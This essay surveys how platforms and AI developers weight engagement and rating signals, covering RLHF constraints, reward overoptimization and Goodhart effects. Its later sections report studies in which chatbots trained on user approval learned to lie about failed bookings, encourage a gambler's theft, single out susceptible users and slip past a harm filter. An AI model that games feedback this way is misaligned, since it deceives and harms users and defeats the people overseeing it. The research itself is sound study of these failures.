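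Facebook's "angry" reaction shows how a hand-set weight can go wrong. In October 2021, *The Washington Post* reported from internal documents that Facebook began counting each emoji reaction as five likes in 2017. Choosing an emoji takes more effort than pressing "like", so engineers took it as a stronger sign of interest. The company's data scientists later found that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. Facebook lowered the angry reaction's weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Its researchers then found that users saw less misinformation and were as active as before.

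An angry-face reaction is an explicit rating, but its target is unclear. A reader may be angry at the post itself, or may be angry at an injustice it describes and glad to have learned about it. Facebook gave "angry" the same weight as "love", so it counted every angry reaction as a request for more such posts.

### Estimating the weights from experiments

Platforms would like to know which weights bring people back over the long run. Cunningham and colleagues found no agreed method for estimating them. One option is to compare many past A/B tests. If test $j$ changed the rate of action $k$ by $\Delta E_{jk}$ and retention by $\Delta R_j$, an analyst can fit

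$$\Delta R_j = \sum_k w_k\, \Delta E_{jk} + \varepsilon_j,$$

where $\varepsilon_j$ is whatever the actions do not explain, and use the fitted $w_k$ as ranking weights. If replies rose mostly in tests where retention also rose, replies would get a high weight.

This takes a great deal of data. X's ranking model makes about sixty predictions per post, so the analyst would need at least sixty tests that changed the feed in different ways. Each test would also have to be very large. If half of all users return, the analyst would need about four million users in each group to detect a change of a tenth of a percentage point by the usual statistical standards. Platforms can get by with fewer users if they run several tests on the same people at once, but then the changes may interact. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that a platform can try only a small part of the possible combinations.

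The tests would also have to run for a long time. According to the same paper, a typical pre-launch test lasts one or two weeks. When YouTube lowered the ranking of tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had more than recovered after three months. An analyst who used the three-week result would have given the quality score a weight with the wrong sign.

Ordinary usage logs are larger and give more precise estimates, but those estimates have an unknown bias that is hard to remove. People who write many replies probably liked the platform already and would have returned anyway, so a model fitted to the logs may overestimate how much writing replies leads people to return.

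Industry participants at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop broadly agreed that, if the aim is retention, actions that take time, effort or intent, such as writing a long comment or following an author, usually deserve more weight than quick ones. X's weights partly fit this pattern. However, Facebook used similar reasoning to favour emoji reactions over likes, and effort did not distinguish anger from approval.

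Changing a weight can also change what the signal means, because people adapt their posts to it. A platform that rewards replies will get more posts that fish for replies. Mick reports that X added labels for such posts to its code in November 2026 but left them switched off at first, and that it has since begun checking them when it builds a feed. Under a rule described in the code, predicted replies to a labelled post earn no points. One switch for this rule is missing from the public code, so the rule may not yet be active. If it is active, X has made the weight on replies depend on why people are replying, which an estimate from older data could not have done.

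### Floors in place of weights

A weighted sum lets a high score on one signal make up for a low score on another. Suppose a chatbot can give either of two answers, with these invented scores. The weights are 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety and either 0.1 or 0.3 for user liking. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared these values in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* when training Meta's chatbot.

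| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | User liking | Total, liking at 0.1 | Total, liking at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.94 |

A wins with the lower weight on liking and B with the higher one. The ranking switches at a weight of about 0.23, which has no obvious meaning, and few developers could say in advance whether they wanted a weight above or below it. Setting a constraint is a more concrete decision. If every answer must score at least 0.8 on safety, B is ruled out at any weight.

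Floors can also select answers that would lose under any weighted sum. Suppose one answer scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for warmth, another scores the reverse, and a third scores 0.45 on both. If the two weights add up to one, the third answer always totals 0.45, while the better of the other two totals at least 0.5. A floor of 0.4 on each score rules out the first two answers and leaves only the third.

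Training algorithms usually handle constraints with a method named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange. Let $R$ be the reward that the developer wants to maximise, $S$ the safety score and $c$ the floor. The Lagrangian form of the problem is

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] + \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[S] - c\big).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ acts as an extra weight on safety that the algorithm adjusts during training. $\lambda$ rises when average safety is below the floor and falls when it is above the floor, but never goes below zero.

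In the example with liking at 0.3 and a safety floor of 0.8, the policy gives B when $\lambda$ is zero. B's safety score is only 0.6, so $\lambda$ begins to rise. The two answers tie when $0.89 + 0.9\lambda = 0.94 + 0.6\lambda$, at $\lambda = 1/6$. Above that value the policy gives A, safety rises above the floor and $\lambda$ falls again. The solution is to give A two thirds of the time and B one third, for an average safety of exactly 0.8. The constraint has in effect raised the weight on safety from 0.3 to about 0.47.

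So a floor on the average still allows B a third of the time. That may be acceptable for a flaw like excessive length. Dangerous medical advice is different, because a careful answer to one person doesn't help the next person who gets a careless one. A developer who wants to rule out B has to apply the floor to each answer.

Dai and colleagues (2023) applied the Lagrangian method to chatbots in *Safe RLHF*. They asked labellers to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so that labellers didn't have to weigh one against the other. From these judgements they trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, then maximised reward while limiting average cost. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53% to about 2.5%. They also tried fixed weights on cost, ranging from 0.01 to 100. Low weights left the model harmful,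 high weights made it less helpful, and none balanced the two as well as the Lagrange multiplier, which changed during training.

Dai and colleagues took both of their signals from labellers. In a hybrid version, developers could maximise a user behaviour, such as copying answers or returning, and base the safety floor on expert ratings. That would limit how much safety the model could lose in gaining users' approval, but only for harms that the experts recognise.

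A constraint can also set an upper limit on a reward. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) studied policies trained on several reward models at once. Each reward was useful only up to a point, after which raising it made the answers worse. They located these points by checking against a separate measure of quality, then used Lagrange multipliers to stop the policy from pushing any reward past its limit. The points moved when the rewards were correlated, so testing each reward alone would have put the limits in the wrong place. A chatbot developer could cap the credit for long conversations in this way, but would need a trustworthy measure of quality to decide where to set the cap.

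*The Perfect Blend*, a 2024 paper by Xu and colleagues at Meta, describes a method called Mixture of Judges. The model being trained writes several answers to a prompt, and judges, which may be simple rules or other language models, test whether each answer breaks a constraint. A judge might check the result of a sum or look for an unnecessary refusal. Training then favours answers that score well and pass. Each kind of task has its own reward model and judges, so answers to mathematics problems and requests for poems need not be scored on the same scale.

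Han and colleagues used a variant of this method to train on heart reactions at Meta. They used separate sets of prompts for helpfulness, safety and user liking, and for each prompt the policy wrote four answers and learned from the best. Their weights therefore divided training effort among three tasks, whereas the invented example above adds three scores for one answer. The model that predicted heart reactions sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, which users seldom reward, and Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety task to counteract this. They report that simply mixing the tasks worked reasonably well, but a mixture sets no minimum for safety, which can still decline as the weight on liking increases.

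### Weights that move with the prompt or the training run

A gating network chooses the weights separately for each prompt. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), Haoxiang Wang and colleagues trained a reward model to score answers on 19 qualities, including honesty, safety and verbosity. A small second network reads the prompt and assigns weights $g_k(x)$ that are never negative and add up to one. The final score is

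$$r(x,y) = \sum_k g_k(x)\, r_k(x,y).$$

Suppose a gate sets the weights for each request, without hand-written rules for topics such as medicine or poetry. For a question about drug doses, it gives helpfulness a weight of 0.4, safety 0.55 and user liking 0.05, and answer A beats answer B by 0.83 to 0.66. For a birthday poem, it gives helpfulness 0.4, safety 0.1 and user liking 0.5, and B wins by 0.79 to 0.51.

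The gate learns its weights from people's choices between answers. If labellers consistently choose the more reassuring answer to medical questions, the gate will learn to give reassurance more weight on those questions. Its weights reflect what people favour for each type of prompt, which may have little to do with how serious a mistake would be.

Other methods change the weights during training. Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, shift effort towards objectives that still have room to improve, so that a policy does not spend its training on a goal it has nearly met. They tested the method on mathematics problems, with accuracy, brevity and clarity as the objectives. Using it with behavioural signals carries a risk, because the signal with the most room to improve may be the easiest to exploit.

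X's feed adapts its weights in a simpler way. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a predicted reply normally counts for 5 points, but 20 when the post is an original and the viewer and poster follow each other. The higher weight favours conversations between people who know each other, and it is the same whether they are discussing football or an election.

### Less weight on engagement for politics and health

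Facebook made its weights depend on the topic. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Cunningham and colleagues, in 2021 the company stopped promoting political posts based on predicted comments and shares, but kept the usual weights for other posts. Two other platforms at the workshop said they also used modified ranking for political and health content.

The reason was that engagement is a worse guide to quality on these subjects. Several participants had found that popular posts tended to be of lower quality, and that this tendency was stronger for posts about politics or health. This argument doesn't depend on the stakes. Even if errors about elections and cake recipes were equally harmful, a sensible designer would give comments less weight on subjects where they are a less reliable sign of quality.

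The harm from errors is a separate reason for caution. Suppose that promoting a good post gains 1 point and promoting a bad one loses $L$ points. If a signal implies that a post is good with probability $p$, promoting it raises the expected score only when $p > L/(1+L)$. That probability must be above 50% for a recipe with $L = 1$ and above 95% for a health claim with $L = 19$. The same number of comments could be enough evidence to promote the recipe but far too little to promote the health claim.

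If a platform removes the weight on comments and shares without replacing them, the remaining signals, such as likes and viewing time, have more influence on the ranking and may share the same faults. Facebook's rule is therefore most useful alongside a direct measure of quality, such as survey answers or ratings by trained reviewers.

### Takeovers and overrides

In robotics and driving, the most informative behavioural signal is often a person taking control. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly and colleagues (2019) had a human expert supervise a car that was learning to drive. The expert took the wheel whenever the car seemed to be getting into danger, and the system trained on what the expert did next. The researchers also recorded how uncertain the learner was at each takeover and used this to set a limit on acceptable risk.

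In *Robot Learning on the Job*, Huihan Liu and colleagues (2022) had people monitor robots doing manipulation tasks and step in when something went wrong. In training, they gave the human corrections half the total weight, though these were a small share of the data. They gave no weight to the robot's actions just before a takeover, because those had probably caused the trouble. In *RLIF*, Luo and colleagues (2023) use only the timing of takeovers and treat each one as a penalty, so the person needs to recognise trouble but doesn't have to demonstrate the right action.

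A takeover is easier to interpret than a missing click because the supervisor has a clear job and is watching. But whether a takeover happens still depends partly on the supervisor. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report how often safety drivers disengage the system, and a company could lower its count by choosing easy roads or telling drivers to wait longer. If the cars were also trained on those takeovers, a driver's delay in stepping in would be counted as approval.

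Hospital software alerts doctors when a prescription may be dangerous, and doctors can override the alert. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. *Overrides of medication-related alerts in outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) examined a sample of overrides and judged only about half of them appropriate. A system that learned to show fewer of the alerts doctors override would save them time but also hide warnings they had been wrong to dismiss.

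High stakes alone therefore do not make behaviour a trustworthy signal. But these settings have an outcome that people agree to avoid, such as a collision or a known drug interaction, and that somebody can check without asking the user. Designers can set a minimum safety standard based on that outcome, then use takeovers or overrides to improve the system beyond it.

Most chatbot conversations have no agreed floor of this kind. Developers do prohibit some content, such as instructions for building weapons, and can enforce those rules on every answer. But there is no accepted minimum for how frank a chatbot should be about a bad business plan, or how much comfort it should offer someone after a quarrel, and careful labellers may disagree about both. Any floor a developer chooses will reflect its own judgement about a trade-off that users might settle differently.

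### When the system misjudges the stakes

Adaptive weighting depends on recognising which cases are serious, and even a few errors can undo most of the benefit. Suppose 1,000 equally provocative political posts compete for 100 places near the top of people's feeds. A classifier recognises 90% of them as political and removes their points for predicted comments and shares, so those 900 posts drop. The 100 it missed keep their points and can fill all 100 places, leaving the top of the feed as provocative as before. People who write posts also learn to avoid the words that the classifier picks up.

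The opposite error affects harmless content. A post about a new baby at the local clinic might be mistaken for health information and lose the comments that would have carried it to the family's friends. X's filters are stricter where such mistakes matter less. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, posts by strangers have to pass a spam filter that catches as much spam as possible, even though it also flags more harmless posts. Posts from accounts the viewer follows skip that filter, because hiding something a person asked to see is a worse mistake.

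Classification errors are a bigger problem for chatbots. If 100 of every 10,000 questions are high-stakes, a classifier that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will miss five high-stakes questions. Of the 590 questions it flags, 495 will be ordinary. A developer who lowers the threshold to catch the last five will flag many more ordinary questions. If the threshold is low enough, every question gets the strict treatment and the system no longer adapts to the stakes.

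User feedback will tend to push the threshold the other way. People dislike unnecessary caution and say so, while someone who received bad advice on a serious question may never find out. Han and colleagues had a related problem with examples in which users' reactions counted against proper refusals. They tried removing these examples with a small safety classifier, but it made only a marginal difference, so they left them in.

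The best evidence that adaptive weights work better than fixed ones comes from tests within a single setting. Dai and colleagues compared the two only in chat, using labellers' definition of harm. The robot studies tested ways of using takeovers in tasks with a clear measure of success, and Cunningham and colleagues describe Facebook's rule for political posts but don't report its effect. None of these studies tested the same adaptive rule both where people agree on the floor and where they don't. A fair comparison would also need to include a fixed rule with strict weights throughout, since that is the simplest protection against a classifier that misses serious cases.

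## Why mixed feedback can still be gamed: theory and simulated users

A hybrid objective trains a system to raise two scores, one from explicit ratings and one from behavioural data. Using both protects users when a trick that raises one score would lower the other, but not when the same trick raises both.

### Quality against flattery

Suppose a chatbot divides a fixed amount of effort between quality, $q$, and flattery, $f$, so that $q^2 + f^2 = 1$. Only quality benefits the user. Ratings reward $q + af$ and behaviour, such as return visits, rewards $q + cf$, where $a$ and $c$ measure how strongly each signal responds to flattery. An objective that weights the two equally rewards $q + kf$, with $k = (a+c)/2$. The highest-scoring answer has $f = kq$, so its quality is

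$$q = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+k^2}}.$$

| $a$ (ratings) | $c$ (behaviour) | Quality, ratings alone | Quality, behaviour alone | Quality, equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

In the last row, the raters mark flattery down, perhaps because they were instructed to, and this cancels the behavioural data's bias towards it. In the first row, both signals reward flattery and the behavioural data rewards it more, so adding that data makes the answers worse.

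The gaming in the first row would also be hard to detect. A completely honest answer scores 1 on both signals. The answer that wins under the equal mix scores 1.06 on ratings and 1.77 on behaviour, although its quality is 29% lower. The change would pass an A/B test that required both scores to improve, as well as a rule that neither score could fall below its old level.

A designer who knew $a$ and $c$ could remove the flattery exactly. With $a = 0.5$ and $c = 1.5$, one and a half times the rating minus half the behavioural score equals $q$. But that formula counts return visits against an answer, and it works only if the guess about $c$ is right. If $c$ were really −0.5, the formula would reward $q + f$ and quality would be 0.71, while a plain average of the two scores would give a perfect answer.

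Early results can be misleading too. Suppose the chatbot starts with $q = 0.5$ and no flattery, well short of its limit. Training on the first row's mix raises quality and flattery together until the chatbot reaches the limit at $q = 0.91$. After that it can raise its score only by giving up quality for flattery, and $q$ falls to 0.71. A developer who checked quality halfway through would see it rising with the score.

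### How quality rises and then falls

The experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* traced a curve of this shape in 2022. The gold reward model that stood in for human judges had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies trained on its labels had between 3 million and 3 billion. The researchers optimised against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the change in gold score was approximately

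$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and the method. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks. Best-of-$n$ does best at half the distance at which its whole gain has disappeared, and reinforcement learning at about 37% of that distance. The researchers fitted the best-of-$n$ formula with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

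Larger proxies and proxies trained on more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings.

More behavioural data would likewise help a platform predict behaviour more accurately, but it would not change $c$ in the flattery example. If people return for flattery, a better predictor of return visits rewards flattery more reliably.

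Later work extended the result to methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods when GPT-4's judgements replaced the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not remove overoptimization. The effect of the amount of preference data is less settled. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the original experiments varied the amount without finding an explicit law.

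Ordinary noise cannot explain the fall in quality, so the errors must have some other structure. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both the reward and the noise follow bell curves with equal variance. Each extra point of proxy score then brings half a point of true reward on average. Selecting harder on the proxy therefore still raises the expected true reward, though by less than the proxy score rises.

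### Extreme errors, and errors that depend on quality

One possibility is that a few outputs have enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether a KL penalty protects against this. Its title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper proves that this protection depends on whether the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve.

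Suppose an error above $t$ occurs with probability $1/t^3$. A policy that produces errors above 1,000 in 1% of its outputs raises its average score by more than 10 points, at a KL divergence of about 0.15 from the starting model. If it instead produces errors above 100,000 in one output out of 10,000, it still gains more than 10 points, but the divergence is only about 0.002. With normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, a divergence that small could raise the average by at most 0.07. So under heavy-tailed errors, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score while staying almost identical to the starting model and being no more useful.

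Star ratings have a maximum, and so do accepted or rejected suggestions. Counts of shares or views have no natural maximum, and they are heavy-tailed because a few posts collect far more than the rest. Adding a heavy-tailed signal to a bounded one makes the total heavy-tailed, however small the positive weight on the heavy-tailed signal. Adding raw counts to ratings could therefore remove protection against gaming that the ratings had alone. Capping the counts restores it, but Kwa and colleagues caution that a cap can do harm where the true value is also heavy-tailed, as with a trading system's profits.

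They also tested two open reward models on random text, chatbot answers and text found by searching for unusually high scores. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. A policy that used the best text from the search 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 points, which is very little for a KL divergence of over 13.

If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the KL penalty raises true value without limit. Kwa and colleagues think independence is the assumption that fails in practice, and that this explains the falling curves. They give an example in which quality follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Scores are noisy for outputs within one standard deviation of the mean and perfectly accurate for all others. Although the scores are right on average at every level of quality, the very highest nearly all belong to mediocre outputs with errors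 that happened to raise their scores, and selecting for them gives an average quality of zero. Weighting signals by precision, which also assumes they are right on average, would not reveal this problem.

### Staying where the proxy still works

A proxy usually looks reasonable because it tracks the goal in ordinary use. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) formalises this by defining a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the outputs of some base policy, such as the model before this stage of training. Under this definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy.

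Their main example is a traffic simulation in which self-driving cars share a road with human drivers. Average speed is a good proxy for short journey times as long as everyone drives normally. A policy trained to maximise average speed blocked the on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway moved freely while other cars waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so ordinary traffic would not have exposed the flaw.

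If $r$ is the correlation, $\Delta\tilde R$ and $\Delta R$ the gains in proxy and true reward over the base policy, and each $\sigma$ the corresponding standard deviation under that policy, then

$$\frac{\Delta R}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta \tilde R}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Here $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. It penalises outputs that were rare under the old policy much more heavily than KL divergence does. At a given distance, the standardised proxy gain can be at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so the formula guarantees an improvement only if the policy achieves more than a fraction $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ of that maximum. That fraction is 60% for a correlation of 0.8. It is 98% for a correlation of 0.2, which one platform reported between predicted and actual survey answers, so the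 guarantee is almost useless there.

A second signal can help by raising the correlation with value. Suppose ratings and behaviour each have a correlation of 0.6 with value. If their errors are independent and equally large, their average has a correlation of 0.73, and the required fraction drops from 80% to 69%. If their errors are identical, the fraction stays at 80%.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in five simulated settings, including chatbot training where a larger reward model served as the true reward. The starting chatbot scored 16.4. Training without a penalty reduced the score to 9.2. Training with the usual KL penalty raised it to 16.8, and training with a chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.9. Both penalties prevented a large loss but improved only slightly on the starting chatbot.

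For an insulin-dosing system, limiting the change in glucose levels worked much better than limiting the change in each dose, which still let slightly low doses add up to dangerous glucose levels. The researchers expect the same distinction to matter for chatbots trained over long conversations, where many small changes to replies could together affect a user in ways the original model would not have.

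### Averaging several reward models

Another defence is to score each answer with an ensemble, a group of reward models whose mistakes may cancel. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, and turned each into five reward models per task. The 25 reward models of each size for a task were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed much more about answers produced by optimising for reward. On two of the three tasks, two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time.

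Ensembles of five reward models resisted over-optimisation better than single models, and ensembles whose members had different pretraining did best. The members still shared some mistakes. Summarisers trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for general quality wrote summaries that were too long, and chatbots overused formulaic layouts. All five reward models gave high scores to these features because they had learned from the same human preferences. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) later proved more generally that, as an ensemble grows, training on it converges to the policy that its average reward favours, so any bias in that average carries over to the policy.

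Ratings and behaviour form a small ensemble drawn from different sources, so their errors will probably vary more than those of five reward models trained on the same labels. That doesn't help if people both rate flattery highly and come back for it.

How the scores are combined also matters. In the flattery example, a designer could reward the lower of the two signals instead of their average. Quality would be 0.89 with $a = 0.5$ and $c = 1.5$, the same as with ratings alone, and would still be 1 with $a = -0.5$ and $c = 0.5$. Using the lower score limits the damage from the signal that flattery inflates more, provided that both signals use the same scale. However, Eisenstein and colleagues found that for ordinary ensembles, taking the minimum worked less well than taking the mean, the median or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement.

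### What none of the signals measures

Even unbiased signals can do harm if they leave something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a recommender system with four goals: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, variety of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100.

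If no amount can fall below zero, a system that maximises only one of the four goals reaches a total value of 10. Maximising two gives 14.1, three gives 17.3 and all four gives 20. Each extra signal helps in this example because it measures something new. But a feed that began with 4.5 of each, a total of 18, would end up worse off under any objective that left out even one goal. Revenue is easy to measure, variety and engagement quality are harder and more costly, and community well-being is extremely hard.

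Their theorem gives a worse result than this example. It assumes that any change to the world, taken far enough, becomes either impossible or undesirable, which is roughly what diminishing returns imply. If an unmeasured quantity can fall low enough, optimising any fixed proxy that omits it will eventually leave the person arbitrarily badly off, whatever optimisation method is used.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. A system could avoid changing anything it doesn't measure, which is difficult for the same reason those things went unmeasured. Or people could revise the proxy at regular intervals, choosing the goals that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. The second remedy gives engineers a theoretical reason to keep revising their ranking weights. These revisions guarantee improvement only if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough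 for people to respond. Somebody also has to notice that a neglected goal is being harmed.

A signal can also reward a step towards the goal as if it were the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that doing this even slightly can cause severe failures. Suppose a chatbot earns 100 points for solving a user's problem, after which the user has nothing to ask for 100 turns. Solving problems then earns about 1 point per turn. If the objective also gives 5 points for each turn of conversation, because people need to talk to the chatbot to get help, this bonus is only a twentieth of the reward for solving a problem. Yet the chatbot earns about five times as much by keeping the conversation going and never solving the problem.

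### When the system changes its users

The arguments so far are about how well the signals measure people's preferences, assuming those preferences are fixed. A system that learns from people's reactions can also raise its score by changing what they like. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this with a model in which the system's actions affect both the world and the standards by which a person judges it.

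In their example, a recommender can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. He dislikes them at first, so the first one scores −100. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he values each later theory at +100. After three recommendations the system's total is +100. Any system that plans more than two steps ahead and maximises Bob's reactions as they occur will convert him. The researchers argue that recommender systems trained with reinforcement learning on engagement have this kind of objective.

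Adding a survey would not reveal the problem. Once Bob has changed, he clicks on conspiracy theories and says he enjoys them, so his behaviour and ratings agree, and both accurately reflect what he now wants. They conflict only with the answers he gave before he changed.

A designer could therefore judge everything by Bob's initial preferences. But if Bob had joined the platform as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories and have no incentive to help him change his mind. A therapy chatbot judged by a client's first answers could likewise reinforce the habits of thought that brought the client to therapy. Making the system plan less far ahead removes some incentives to influence people but can create others.

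Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's preferences should count, and found that each one either permits influence most people would object to or is so cautious that the system often does nothing. They also point out that the same numbers could describe welcome influence. Few people would object if the −100 stood for a beginner's dislike of practice and the +100 for a musician's enjoyment of playing. Feedback data alone can't distinguish the two cases, so somebody has to make a moral judgement about which changes are legitimate.

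### Training a chatbot on simulated approval

Researchers have tested whether these incentives have an effect in practice by using language models in place of people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta chatbot that had already been through safety training. In most of the experiments, the same model also played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10 as they would. The researchers counted the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on these, collected new conversations and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

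They used about 128,000 opening prompts across four kinds of conversation:

- Users in a therapy-style chat wanted encouragement for a harmful habit, such as gambling or heavy drinking.
- Users asked the chatbot to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool always failed and only the chatbot could see the error.
- Users asked whether to try something risky, such as smoking, and later rated the chatbot according to how the experience had felt.
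- Users asked political questions that gave away their own opinions.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. The chatbot told users that failed bookings had succeeded. It left out the drawbacks of risky choices and agreed with extreme political views. When a pharmacist with a gambling problem considered selling medicines from work to pay for lottery tickets, the chatbot called the plan clever and gave advice on how to avoid being noticed. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour.

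In these first tests every simulated user rewarded harmful answers, which is unrealistic for the therapy chats, so the researchers made most of the simulated users in those chats reward good advice. Even when only 2% still rewarded harmful answers, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

At first the chatbot could rely on a profile that described susceptible users as gullible or dependent. In later tests, with equal numbers of susceptible and other users, it also learned to tell them apart by an arbitrary clue, such as preferring red to blue. In another test, the two groups began with identical messages and differed only in how they reacted. The chatbot behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

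Harm concentrated in so few people would barely change the average rating. If 2% of users lowered their ratings from four stars to one in a later survey, the average would fall by only 0.06 stars. The susceptible users in this experiment would not even lower their ratings, since they were pleased with the answers.

As the first of two protections, the researchers mixed standard safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce harm in the therapy chats, even when such examples made up 75% of the data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Those tests were poor at detecting such harm. Training on user feedback often left the scores unchanged, including in the therapy setting when 2% of users were susceptible.

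They also had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried a general instruction, a longer set of principles, a five-point scale of harm and a version that used the removed conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was consistently the best. In the booking chats, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed much of this, although its input showed the failed booking and its instructions listed hiding such errors as an example of deception.

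These experiments used only ratings as feedback, so they do not test a hybrid objective directly. A behavioural signal would probably have helped with the false bookings, because a traveller without a ticket soon contacts the company. It would probably have helped less in the therapy chats, since someone who depends on a chatbot and likes its encouragement has good reason to return.

### Competing for an audience

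In many markets the signal is a choice between competitors. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win customers, voters and social media users. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 personas played by GPT-4o-mini commented on both and chose one. One training method used only the messages that most personas preferred, while the other also taught the model to predict the personas' comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

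After training with comments, the models had win rates of 50.5% to 57.5% against their earlier versions. GPT-4o then checked the messages for harmful content.

| Share of messages flagged | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign messages | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
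| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Results got worse in nine of the ten comparisons. The headline 189% increase in disinformation is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of social media posts, while Llama's posts became more accurate. Some of the invented details were small. One post changed a death toll of at least 78 to 80, and one sales pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material.

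Several of the changes are so small that they are weak evidence on their own. Qwen's sales pitches hardly became more persuasive, and about four more pitches out of 1,024 contained misrepresentation. El and Zou repeated the GPT-4o checks three times, which measures how consistent the checker is but not how much the results would vary if they retrained the models.

They also repeated the experiment with personas defined by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Populist rhetoric and misrepresentation again increased, by 19% and 18% on average. Disinformation in campaign messages did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell by 6%. The effects on populist rhetoric and misrepresentation are therefore more convincing than the other two.

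In one test, real people compared pairs of product descriptions and chose the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56%), almost exactly the rate among simulated customers. This is good evidence that the sales training made the pitches more persuasive to people, but it does not show whether real customers would keep rewarding false claims after the product arrived.

### The limits of simulated users

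Simulations let researchers study harmful training without exposing anyone to it. They can show that a particular incentive is enough to produce manipulation, but not how common that manipulation would be. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their booking tool failed unrealistically often and that risky choices don't usually make people happier with the chatbot that recommended them. Their argument needs only a small minority of real users to reward harmful answers, which is plausible, but nobody can estimate the size of that minority from a simulation.

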